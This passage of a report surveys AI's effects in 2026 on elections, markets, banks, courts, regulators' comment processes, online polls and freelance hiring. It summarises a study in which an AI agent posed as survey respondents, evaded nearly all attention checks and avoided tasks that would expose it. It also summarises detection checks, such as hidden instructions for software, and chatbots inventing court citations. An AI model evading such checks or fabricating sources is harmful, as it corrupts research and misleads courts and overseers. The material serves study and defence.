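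Judgements that AI had a modest effect in 2026 conflict less than they seem to with the large effects found in the laboratory, which came mostly from conversations with chatbots. AI advertising in 2026 was mainly videos that people watched in passing, often about candidates they already liked or disliked. Conversations with chatbots about the election were fairly rare, and Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that people asked chatbots for political facts much more often than for advice such as whom to vote for. The midterms therefore did not really test conversation, the method that had worked best in the laboratory, and a later election in which many people discuss their vote with an assistant could turn out differently.

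Campaigns could answer part of this question by showing an AI advertisement in randomly chosen areas and comparing the results with those in other areas, but they would have little reason to publish what they learned.

### What voters believe

An election also needs the losers to accept the result, and what people believe AI did affects this as well as what it actually did. The Center for Transparent and Trusted Elections at the University of California San Diego found that about 61 per cent of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the midterms, KPBS reports. The figure was 58 per cent among Democrats and 66 per cent among Republicans, even though Republicans had benefited from most of the AI advertising. In September, Clark and Kiderra's *Fewer Than Half of Americans Expect Free and Fair Midterms* had already described worries about AI in both parties.

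These answers measure anxiety, and people can be anxious about something that had no effect. Voters' reports of their own experience are only a little more informative. In the Scripps News poll of 1,000 registered voters, more than four in ten said they had believed something in a political advertisement was real and later learned that AI had made it. This leaves out anyone who never found out, and some respondents probably misremembered. About half said they had seen AI advertisements for Democrats, although Democrats accounted for only about 14 per cent of the spending that the Wesleyan project had identified a month earlier. Some may have mistaken real footage for AI.

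Americans' trust in the vote count has risen and fallen for reasons that have little to do with AI. *Surveying Public Trust in American Elections* (Center for Transparent and Trusted Elections, 2026) reports that the share of Americans confident in the national count rose from 70 per cent just before the 2024 election to 77 per cent just after it. The wide gap in confidence between supporters of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris disappeared once Trump had clearly won. By around the start of 2026, overall confidence had dropped to 60 per cent, with declines among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

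That drop came before nearly all of the AI advertising of 2026, so the advertising cannot have caused it. *UCSD survey finds fewer than half of Americans trust US elections* (Gotta, 2026) lists the main sources of distrust as the redrawing of electoral districts, the threat of immigration officers at polling places and Trump's repeated claims of fraud. Because many Americans already doubt election results, convincing AI-generated evidence of fraud could do more harm in the US than where trust is high. Bode and Groome report that election officials told researchers they regard trust as their most valuable asset and worry that AI content will erode it.

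### Real evidence dismissed as fake

Deepfakes can also help dishonest politicians who don't make them, because once people know that AI can fabricate a recording, someone caught on a genuine one can claim that it is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend". Tuquero gives several examples from 2024. Trump claimed that a real video montage of his gaffes and a real crowd at a Harris rally were AI-generated. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI after CNN linked him to offensive comments on a pornography forum, and he lost by a wide margin.

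The best measurements come from five survey experiments that Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, and some groups then read a statement from the politician calling the story false. The denial won back some support and worked better than an apology or silence when participants had read about the scandal, but it had little or no effect when they had seen it on video.

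The dividend therefore seems real but limited, at least for written reports. The reassuring result on video is the most likely to be out of date, because the experiments took place before anyone with an app could produce a realistic clip in minutes. By the autumn of 2026, a large share of American voters said they had recently been fooled by a video. It is plausible that this makes people quicker to dismiss other videos, but the experiments did not test it.

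Voters also cannot easily check for themselves whether a recording is genuine. The Brennan Center's tests showed that chatbots often accept fakes as authentic, but not how often they call genuine recordings fake, which is the mistake that helps a politician who denies a real one. The person who made the recording can sometimes produce the original file or a second witness. But a voter who sees only the clip and the denial a few days before polling will find it easiest to believe whichever side they already support.

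## Market shocks, stress tests and supervisors' findings

Voters lose nothing by believing a forged recording, but traders can lose money by believing one and make money by being the first to discover it is fake. Share markets therefore correct many false prices within minutes. They offer much less protection against bad news that is true, and the banks and computer systems they depend on have weaknesses that no trader can profit from fixing.

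### How traders correct a false price

If a false report of a factory fire pushes a share worth 100 down to 95, anyone who knows the report is false can buy the share and sell it at 100 once the truth comes out. These purchases push the price back up, sometimes before the company issues a denial.

In practice, traders have to guess. Suppose that the share would fall further, to 75, if the fire turned out to be real, and let p be the probability that the report is false. Buying at 95 gains 5 with probability p and loses 20 otherwise, so it pays on average only if

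5p > 20(1 − p),

which means that p must be above 0.8. Prices should therefore recover fastest from rumours that outsiders can check. Anybody near the factory can see whether it is burning. Outsiders cannot check a forged recording of a finance director admitting to a hole in the accounts, and the company would probably deny the recording whether or not it was genuine. AI makes such forgeries cheap, so past recoveries from cruder fakes may be a poor guide to the next one.

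Buyers also need money to steady a falling market. In September 2022, British pension schemes that had invested in government bonds with borrowed money had to sell as prices fell, which pushed prices down further. Too few investors were able or willing to buy, so the Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds over about two weeks to stop the cycle. Regulators then pressed the funds involved to hold larger reserves. When the conflict in the Middle East shook the same market in 2026, sales by hedge funds again amplified the fall, but the market absorbed them. The July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) attributes this partly to the resilience that funds like those involved in 2022 had built up.

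### Circuit breakers

The main American circuit breaker compares the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, with its level at the previous day's close. A fall of 7 per cent, and again a fall of 13 per cent, stops all share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. After a close of 6,000, the halts would come at 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. A separate rule pauses trading for five minutes in any single share whose price moves too far too fast.

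A halt gives people time to check a rumour, find cash or switch off a faulty program, but it cannot help much when the bad news is true. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 reached the first threshold on four days and still fell by about a third from its February peak. The rule also misses slower declines. An index that lost 6 per cent a day for five days would fall by 27 per cent without triggering a halt.

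A badly designed circuit breaker can make selling worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The two thresholds were so close that investors had good reason to sell before the market reached the second. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule.

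### Shocks since 2010

The table compares six shocks by cause and recovery time. Prices moved because of an error or a lie in the first four, and because investors changed their minds about future profits in the last two.

| Shock | Cause | Largest fall | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, May 2010 | A large automated sale in a nervous market | Dow Jones index down about 9% on the day | Most of it within about 20 minutes |
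| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Faulty trading software | Dozens of shares moved by more than 5% | Mostly the same day |
| Associated Press tweet, April 2013 | False news from a hacked account | US indices down about 1% | Minutes |
| Pentagon image, May 2023 | A fake picture of an explosion | S&P 500 down about 0.3% | Minutes |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | A strong and apparently cheap Chinese AI model | Nvidia down 17% in a day | More than four months |
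| AI sell-off, November 2026 | Doubts about the cost and pace of AI investment | Nvidia down more than 29% in three weeks | None by 20 November |

On 6 May 2010 an investment fund used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts that track the S&P 500. US regulators later found that the program sold without regard to price or time. High-speed traders bought the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, and then many automated buyers withdrew. An automatic five-second pause in the futures market was enough for buyers to start returning. The market-wide circuit breaker was not triggered, because it then required a fall of at least 10 per cent.

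Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from the earlier level. People who had sold at half price fell short of that threshold, so their losses were permanent even though the market was working again by mid-afternoon.

In 2012, a technician at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, failed to copy new software to one of the firm's eight servers. The old code on that server sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes. Share prices soon settled, but Knight lost about $460 million, needed a rescue within days and merged with a rival the following year.

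The two shocks caused by false news were even shorter. In 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account and announced explosions at the White House. Companies in the S&P 500 briefly lost about $136 billion in value. In 2023 a picture of smoke near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, moved prices by less than a third as much. Both stories concerned famous buildings surrounded by reporters, so traders could be confident within minutes that they were false.

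These four shocks may make markets look more resilient than they are, because people noticed all of them. The list would not include an unexposed lie about an obscure company, or the kind of lasting mispricing that trading programs produced in simulations when they learned to restrain their trading.

Future errors might involve many firms' programs at once. Breeden (2026), speaking as the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asks in *Agents of change* whether markets need "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A switch that stopped only AI programs could worsen a fall in prices, because it would remove buyers along with sellers. In 2010, prices fell furthest after automated buyers had left. Halting all trading avoids this problem, and nobody has to work out which orders came from AI.

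### When the bad news is true

In the simplest model of a share price, a company earns the same profit every year and investors require a fixed yearly return:

price = expected yearly profit ÷ required return.

A profit of 5 and a required return of 5 per cent give a share price of 100. If investors learn that the profit will be 4, the price drops to 80. The share is now worth 80, so investors have no special reason to buy it and push the price back up. A rise in interest rates can have a similar effect. If investors require 6 per cent instead of 5, the original profit of 5 is worth about 83.

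A market that moves from 100 to 80 in this way is working properly. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell by more than three-quarters after the internet boom ended in 2000 and took 15 years to regain its peak. Investors lost a lot of money, but the exchange kept pricing and trading shares throughout.

The AI sell-off of November 2026 contained both kinds of price movement. AI-related shares fell sharply after the US midterm elections as investors reassessed the scale, pace and cost of AI investment, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026). Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia on 12 November. Jagran Josh's *NVIDIA Stock Crash* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 14.3 per cent that day but closed only 4.3 per cent down. The loss had already narrowed to 7.6 per cent about fifteen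 minutes after trading began, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq fall as Nvidia CEO’s exit rattles AI stocks*. By then two rival chipmakers, AMD and Broadcom, had risen by 4.3 and 5.5 per cent, which suggests that traders were already distinguishing trouble at Nvidia from trouble across the industry.

The recovery did not last, and by 20 November Nvidia had lost more than 29 per cent of its value since the end of October, despite strong results, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026). The resignation accounts for only part of this loss. Nvidia lost about $493 billion in value in the week of the resignation, including $182 billion on the day itself.

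The price alone cannot show whether 29 per cent was too much, and a fall that follows true news can still reverse. In January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it said had cost little to train. The news was true, but investors later decided that cheaper AI might increase demand for chips. Such reversals depend on opinion and can take months, because no one can settle the matter with a denial.

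There is no good evidence that AI trading programs caused the 2026 sell-off. The Bank of England points instead to hedge funds that sold shares to reduce their borrowing. Breeden said in June that trading firms were still using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, though she thought this could change quickly. So there is not yet a clear real-world case of the herding that researchers have produced in artificial markets.

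### How borrowing spreads a fall

Some investors have to sell when prices fall, whatever they think the shares are worth. A leveraged exchange-traded fund, for example, promises its investors a fixed multiple of the market's daily return. Suppose that such a fund has 100 of its investors' money, borrows another 100 and holds shares worth 200. If prices drop by 10 per cent, the shares are worth 180 and the investors' stake is 80. To get back to twice the stake, the fund must hold 160, so it has to sell 20. In general,

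forced sale = L(L − 1) × percentage fall × investors' money,

where L is the multiple. With L at 3, the same fall forces a sale of 60. The Bank of England found evidence in South Korea's share market that such sales can amplify falls, and hedge funds with borrowed money face similar pressure from their lenders.

The November sell-off mostly hurt the share market. Major indices were down by only about 4–6 per cent over three months, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, and the Bank of England judged that spillovers to other markets were limited. But investors demanded sharply higher interest rates on the weakest US corporate debt and from some lower-quality AI borrowers. iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* reports that companies shelved some planned bond sales.

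Borrowing to build data centres has grown quickly. Schroeder's *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (2026) reports figures from the Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability. By October, companies had issued $680 billion of debt linked to advanced computing in 2026, about five times as much as in the whole of 2023. Such debt made up nearly a third of borrowing by financially strong companies outside finance, up from less than 6 per cent three years earlier. Counting guarantees and leases that have not yet begun, the total commitment could exceed $3 trillion. The Bank of England estimates a total of more than $4 trillion for the largest cloud companies, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). The two figures probably overlap a good deal.

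Some of this finance is circular. A chipmaker may invest in a small AI company, or guarantee its loans, and the company then spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. According to the Federal Reserve, the largest firms might absorb the losses in a downturn and protect everyone else, or they might turn out to have far more at stake than their balance sheets show. Outsiders cannot easily tell which is more likely, and that uncertainty could itself make lenders lend less to sound borrowers.

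A large enough fall in share prices could affect people who own no shares, because households that feel poorer spend less, lenders become cautious, and the AI investment that has been supporting growth dries up. According to MoneyAM, the Bank of England examined a hypothetical case in July in which a fall in AI shares leads to a sharp drop in share prices generally, particularly in the United States, and then reduces British economic output. The scenario does not estimate how likely such a crash is, and November's fall was too small to test whether these effects would follow.

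Supervisors are fairly confident about banks. The European Central Bank (ECB) called the euro area's banks "well positioned" to absorb shocks in its November review but found safeguards less developed at some other financial firms, according to The Brussels Times (2026). The Bank of England gave a similar assessment of British banks and proposed to lower their capital requirements, the amount of shareholders' money they must have to absorb losses before depositors are at risk. The reduction equals about 0.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets (loans and investments adjusted for how risky they are), or £500 million for a bank with £100 billion of them. The Bank of England argues that enough capital would remain, but the timing is awkward because it warned on the same day of a growing risk that several weaknesses in the financial system would cause trouble at once.

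The Federal Reserve's survey is much weaker evidence. Twenty of its 23 contacts (87 per cent) named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50 per cent in May. With so few contacts, a single answer shifts the result by more than four percentage points. The contacts answered in September and October, before the November sell-off. "AI" also covered several worries, including share prices, complex borrowing and cyberattacks. The rise suggests that informed people became more worried, but it does not measure the danger.

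### Attacks on several firms at once

The survey's respondents thought that cyberattacks and government debt could have the most serious consequences, according to 樊 (2026) in *美联储重磅报告*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. They named another risk most often, and only 43 per cent named cyberattacks as a separate risk.

They have good reason to be concerned, because leading AI models are increasingly able to find software flaws and exploit several in sequence, which makes larger-scale attacks possible. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. But Breeden points out that publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can study it to identify the flaw and then attack firms that have not yet installed it. She adds that freely available models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

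Banks therefore need to install software fixes quickly, but rushing them can also cause failures. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled about 8.5 million computers worldwide. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days in some organisations.

The CrowdStrike failure hit so many firms because they all used the same supplier. Suppose ten banks each run their own system, and each system has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is practically zero. If all ten banks instead rely on one supplier with the same 1 per cent chance of failure, the chance that they all fail together is 1 per cent. Each bank's own risk is the same in both cases, so a supervisor who inspected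 the banks one by one could miss the difference.

Sharing a supplier can benefit a small bank, since a large cloud company can usually afford better security. But it also replaces many small failures with a few large ones. The Bank of England cites recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft as examples of such large failures, and expects AI adoption to create more shared dependencies. The trade body UK Finance notes that even a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms.

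Britain has created a system to regulate suppliers that are critical to finance, but the Bank of England says more work is needed to put it into operation. The Bank is also considering tests that simulate AI-enabled attacks on several firms at once. Serious attacks are already increasing. Oakes, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, cites more than 200 nationally significant cyber incidents in Britain in 2025, up from 89 in 2024. That count covers the whole economy, so it is only a rough guide to the pressure on banks.

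### Bank runs at the speed of software

Banks lend out most of the money that customers deposit, so even a sound bank can fail if too many customers withdraw at once. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned in a speech on 16 November that AI agents acting for ordinary customers could speed up such bank runs and overwhelm the usual safeguards, according to the broadcaster CNA.

Bank runs had already become much faster without AI. In September 2008 customers of Washington Mutual, an American savings bank, withdrew $16.7 billion in ten days, about 9 per cent of its deposits. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, about a quarter of its deposits, and were expected to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, but regulators closed the bank first.

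Suppose a bank can raise enough cash to repay 20 per cent of its deposits. If customers withdraw 1 per cent a day, its managers have 20 days to borrow more, sell assets or find a buyer. At 25 per cent a day, they have less than a day. If AI agents that control a quarter of the deposits all withdraw them within a minute of the same news, the managers have no time to do any of this, and any help must already be in place.

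Agents might also calm a run if they reasoned well. American deposit insurance covers $250,000 per customer at each bank, so an agent looking after an ordinary family's savings should conclude that it doesn't need to withdraw them. At Silicon Valley Bank, however, most of the money belonged to businesses with far more than that on deposit. Moving money also takes an agent very little effort, so one instructed simply to keep the money safe may withdraw it at the first rumour. Nobody has yet observed a run involving agents, so these are only reasoned guesses.

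Circuit breakers would work much less well for deposits than for shares. Investors lose little if they cannot trade for 15 minutes, but a bank that refuses withdrawals has already stopped performing its function, and the refusal may frighten customers of other banks. Barr raised the related problem that a bank may be unable to confirm that an agent has its customer's permission. If the bank blocks agents it cannot verify during a run, it will also block some genuine customers, who may take that as proof that the bank is in trouble.

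A central bank that can lend to sound banks immediately, at any hour, would be a better safeguard. Central banks lend against assets the borrower has pledged, and Silicon Valley Bank had not arranged to pledge enough in time. Banks and supervisors are well able to prepare those assets in advance now, though the work is tedious. Governments can also stop a run after it has begun. Three days after the worst withdrawals, the US authorities guaranteed all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits, including those above the insurance limit.

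### Getting a bank running again

Regulators have detailed plans for a bank that runs out of money. Deposit insurance protects its customers, and if the bank is large, some of its debt can be converted into capital to keep it open. Regulators are less well prepared for a bank that has enough money but whose computers have stopped working. Breeden raised three possible remedies as questions for central banks to consider, not yet as proposals.

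One is for another bank to take over the attacked bank's basic services. Her model is Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, which began in 2022 and keeps a shared network of branches open during power cuts. A cyberattack could be harder to handle than a power cut, because the second bank would need to know how much money each customer had. If the attackers had altered the records of customers' balances, the second bank would need a recent copy that they could not reach. Without one, it might have to give each customer a small fixed allowance until accountants had worked out the balances.

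Another safeguard is a completely separate system, ready to take over when the main one fails. This protects against a fire or a broken cable, but if both systems run the same software, one attack may disable both. Building the reserve system from different software would give much better protection but cost far more.

The last is the ability to rebuild from "bare metal", which means wiping the machines and reinstalling everything from copies known to be clean. This is slow but removes intruders more thoroughly than repairing a running system. It requires staff who understand the system well enough to rebuild it and a copy that predates the attack. If an intruder has been quietly altering records for a month, that month's backups may also be corrupted.

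International rules are at an early stage. Breeden notes that on 10 June the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, began consulting on sound practices for adopting AI. The board cannot enforce these practices, so their effect will depend on how national regulators use them. In Britain, the FCA (2026), the Bank of England and the Treasury told firms in a May statement on AI and cyber resilience to consider automated defences that can match the speed of AI-driven attacks, and to be able to recover quickly.

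The best evidence on whether banks could recover from a severe cyberattack comes from a test the ECB ran in 2024. The ECB asked 109 banks how they would respond if an attack got past all their defences and damaged the databases of their core systems. The scenario specified the damage but not the attacker's tools, so it did not test banks against AI in particular. The ECB concluded that banks had recovery plans in place but needed to improve them. Only 28 of the banks had to carry out a real recovery exercise, and the results for the other 81 rest on questionnaires and documents.

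## Case reports from courts, public consultations, polls and hiring

A bank knows when its computers have stopped working, but a court, regulator or polling firm may not notice when the documents it receives gradually become less informative. These institutions treat effort as information. A long letter to a regulator suggests that the writer cares about a rule, and a tailored job application suggests that the applicant has read the advertisement. Economists call such an act a costly signal, because it conveys information only as long as it takes effort.

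### Why cheap text carries less information

Suppose that a carefully tailored letter raises a programmer's chance of winning a $100 job by 10 percentage points. The letter is then worth $10 to the programmer. Someone who understands the job might write it with $4 worth of effort, while someone who does not would need $15 worth. Only the first will bother, so the employer learns something from the letter. The signal works as long as

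cost to a strong applicant < value of the letter < cost to a weak applicant.

If AI cuts the cost of writing a good letter to a few cents for both applicants, both send one, and the employer can no longer use the letters to tell them apart.

Text that takes little effort to produce can also overload an institution. An office that can clear 100 filings a day keeps up when 90 arrive. If 120 arrive, its backlog grows by 20 a day and reaches 5,000 after 250 working days, about a year. A new filing then waits 50 working days. Even if arrivals fall back to 90, the backlog shrinks by only 10 a day and takes another 500 working days to clear.

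More staff or faster software can fix overload, but they help much less with a loss of meaning, because a clerk who reads twice as many indistinguishable letters still can't tell which ones to believe.

Much of the evidence on both problems consists of case reports, which show that a failure can happen but not how often, because nobody records the filings and letters that caused no trouble.

### Invented cases in court filings

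Judges could once assume that the earlier judgments lawyers cited existed, but chatbots sometimes invent judgments with plausible names and quotations. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing that cited at least six non-existent decisions. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers supplied the text of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up.

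The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has since collected such cases in *AI Hallucination Cases*, which listed 1,455 of them by 17 May 2026. By 10 October the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal technology firm Vaquill. The list grew by about five cases a day between those dates, although some of the additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

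The database mostly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) says the true number must be higher because judges miss some fabrications and don't mention others in their decisions, and because most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings rarely reach the databases that researchers search. Some of the growth may also be due to judges looking harder. Since American state courts receive tens of millions of cases a year, invented citations could be many times more common than the database shows and still affect only a small share of cases.

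An invented judgment is fairly easy to expose, because anyone with access to a legal database can look it up. The main difficulty is the time this takes. If each citation takes three minutes to check, a brief with 20 citations takes an hour, although a chatbot may have written it in a minute. Real cases that a filing misdescribes take longer to catch, because someone has to read the judgment. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53 per cent were invented cases and 26 per cent were real cases misdescribed.

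The opposing lawyer has a good reason to do this work and usually the skill. If the other side has no lawyer or does not appear, the judge has to do it. Courts can still reach a sound decision after such errors are found. In May 2026 a Louisiana judge found seven false or distorted quotations in a motion written with Claude, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). A clerk had warned the lawyer about invented quotations in the first draft, but he asked Claude to correct them and filed the result unread. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a course, but granted part of the motion because it had merit.

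### People without a lawyer

According to Legal Reader, 60 per cent of the American cases involved people representing themselves. Nobody knows what share of all AI-assisted filings in American courts comes from such people, so the figure doesn't show that they use AI more carelessly than lawyers do.

They also have the most to gain. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough with 92 per cent of their serious civil legal problems. A tenant who would once have missed the deadline to contest an eviction can now ask a chatbot to explain the notice and draft a reply. These gains are harder to count than the failures, because a judge has no reason to point out that a filing was sound. A rise in filings may mean that a court is serving people it used to miss, even as its backlog grows.

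Courts have responded mainly with penalties. KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, possibly a record. Similar errors have brought anything from a warning to suspension, so lawyers cannot easily predict the consequences. Some courts require lawyers to label work they produced with AI. Joe Patrice, an editor at the legal website Above the Law, expects these labels to become useless because AI will soon be part of nearly all the software lawyers use, so every document will carry one.

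A rule that makes filers responsible for checking is more likely to last. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions that one US state changed its court rules, about three years after the New York case, to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Lawyers can reasonably be expected to comply, since they already had a duty to read what they cite. The rule could be a barrier for people without a lawyer. Even the New York lawyers blamed their limited subscription to a research service, and a tenant may have no subscription. Specialised legal AI doesn't remove the need to check. A 2025 article found that leading research tools gave false answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time, although newer versions may do better.

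Courts could avoid shutting these people out by checking citations themselves. Charlotin has built software that does this automatically. A court that ran it on every filing could return faulty filings for correction within minutes, before a judge or an opponent spent time on them.

### Letters to regulators and legislators

A court can check whether a citation is real, but a regulator has no similar test for whether a citizen means what a letter says. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air regulator rejected rules that would have phased down gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them. A spokesperson for the regulator called the number unusually high, Canary Media reports. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology, the comments came through CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots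 campaigns. A public affairs consultant has taken credit for the campaign.

The board voted 7–5, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?*, so two members changing sides would have reversed the result. Nobody has shown that the emails changed any member's vote. The emails gave the regulator accurate information if 20,000 residents opposed the rules and AI merely helped them say so, but they were forgeries if the campaign used people's names without their consent. Environmental and public health groups were still asking for an investigation the following year.

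In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent over 7,000 American state legislators more than 30,000 emails, some written by people and others by GPT-3, an early language model. Legislators answered the GPT-3 emails less often, but by under two percentage points. This suggests that their offices could hardly tell the two kinds apart, and current models write far better than GPT-3. It doesn't show that the emails influenced anyone, because a reply takes little effort.

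People submitted fake public comments in bulk before generative AI existed. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Many of the fake comments repeated the same wording, so software could group them. AI can phrase each comment differently, which makes such grouping much less useful.

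A regulator that reads comments only for new facts and arguments loses little when 20,000 people make the same point. AI can help by summarising the arguments and finding the rare comment that contains something new. The harm comes when officials treat the number of comments as a measure of public feeling. To check that number, they could write to a random sample of the senders and ask whether they sent the comment. If 200 replied, and they were typical, the regulator would know the share of false comments to within about seven percentage points.

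Compulsory identity checks would be stricter, but they would discourage employees who want to report on their own industry and immigrants who are nervous about giving a government their address. Officials may instead rely on phone calls and meetings, which favour people with free time and organisations with lobbyists. Repair has also been slow. The New York findings appeared in 2021, more than three years after the commission repealed the rules.

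### AI agents that answer polls

Most online pollsters assume that a coherent answer came from a person. Westwood tested this assumption in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) by building an AI agent that answered surveys as a made-up person. For each survey, it received an age, income, home state and other personal details. It remembered its earlier answers and typed one letter at a time, with occasional mistakes. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention checks, the questions that pollsters use to catch bots and careless people. It also declined nearly every task that would have given it away, such as reciting the US Constitution.

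A very small number of such agents could change the result of a close poll. Westwood collected seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which had about 1,600 respondents on average. In a poll of that size, a one-point lead amounts to 16 people, so 17 fake respondents who backed the other candidate would reverse it. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed the leader in these polls, and that 55 to 97 would have put the new lead outside the margin of error.

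Some survey researchers think Westwood overstated the danger. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a panel that tracks each member's identity, device and past answers. One of them works for the survey panel Prolific, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected their letter, but their distinction is sound, and his experiment didn't test whether an agent could stay on a panel.

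Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents answering surveys on real panels. They tested 12 detection checks on people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that caught AI agents but rarely flagged a human. One check looked for unnatural typing, and another hid an instruction in transparent text that only software would read. The table shows how many respondents failed at least one of the five checks.

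| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test (%) |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4 |
| Prolific | 6.0 |
| Verasight | 8.6 |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8 |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8 |
| Clickworker | 14.3 |
| Qualtrics | 19.6 |
| Amazon's Mechanical Turk | 41.0 |

These figures don't measure AI use alone, because a person who pastes in an answer or looks one up can also fail. The samples were small (76 to 205 people per platform), and Prolific's rate was not clearly different from that of the people tested in person. A study funded by Prolific found likely AI text in fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in around 16 per cent of those from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The study used people with a record of reliable answers, which probably lowered the rate. Westwood objects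 that Prolific has a financial stake and has not let outsiders examine its detector. In both studies, the results depended heavily on the platform. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that many agents escaped their tests. The designer of the one agent they never caught knew all the tests in advance, and the agent cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. People who fake answers for money would lose money using it, but someone who wants to shift a poll could get 50 such responses for only about $310. Getting 50 accounts onto the panel and into the poll would be harder.

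People also produce bad data. The survey researcher Leib Litman found people on social media trading advice on how to get into surveys and selling accounts, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Genuine participants may ask a chatbot for an answer. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted text, or tried to, on a page with an open question.

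### What keeps a poll honest

Pollsters had a better way to recruit respondents before chatbots arrived. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) explains that the center draws home addresses at random and invites people by post, so nobody can sign up uninvited. A fraudster with five AI accounts on ordinary panels could in theory earn $30,000 a month. Pew's panel members have one account each and take fewer than two surveys a month at about $11 each, so cheating would earn them at most $22 a month. The American National Election Studies and the General Social Survey, two long-running academic surveys, also interview people face to face, which almost rules out AI respondents.

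These methods cost much more, so pollsters with small budgets, such as a local newspaper covering a council race, are the most likely to go without them. Cheaper identity checks can exclude real people. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three ways of screening a survey of 11,114 Americans. Matching respondents to a national voter file made the results less accurate because it removed genuine respondents. People who have recently moved or never registered are probably the hardest to match.

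None of these safeguards helps if the pollster is a fraud. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted in October 2026 that it had made up most of its results. Several well-known polling averages had included its polls, and AI systems had repeated them in answers about 15 midterm races. The aggregator FiftyPlusOne exposed the firm within five days of receiving its raw data, but Wedgewood had been publishing since June. This kind of fraud would be easier to catch if pollsters routinely published their raw data, though a firm could use AI to generate more convincing data.

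The vote count on election day can show that an election poll was false, but there is no such check on polls about subjects such as immigration or taxes, so an error in them could mislead politicians for years.

### Job applications on a freelance platform

Hiring offers better evidence than courts, public consultations or polls, because one platform recorded millions of applications before and after chatbots arrived. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 61,000 small programming jobs on Freelancer.com from January 2021 to July 2024. Applicants name a price and send a short letter. The researchers used a language model to score how well each letter fitted the job. A letter got no credit for tailoring if the applicant had copied it almost word for word from another application.

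| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Median time spent on an application | 42 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Average length of letter | 89 words | 111 words |
| Applicants never hired on the platform before | 71% | 84% |
| Average winning bid | $113 | $108 |

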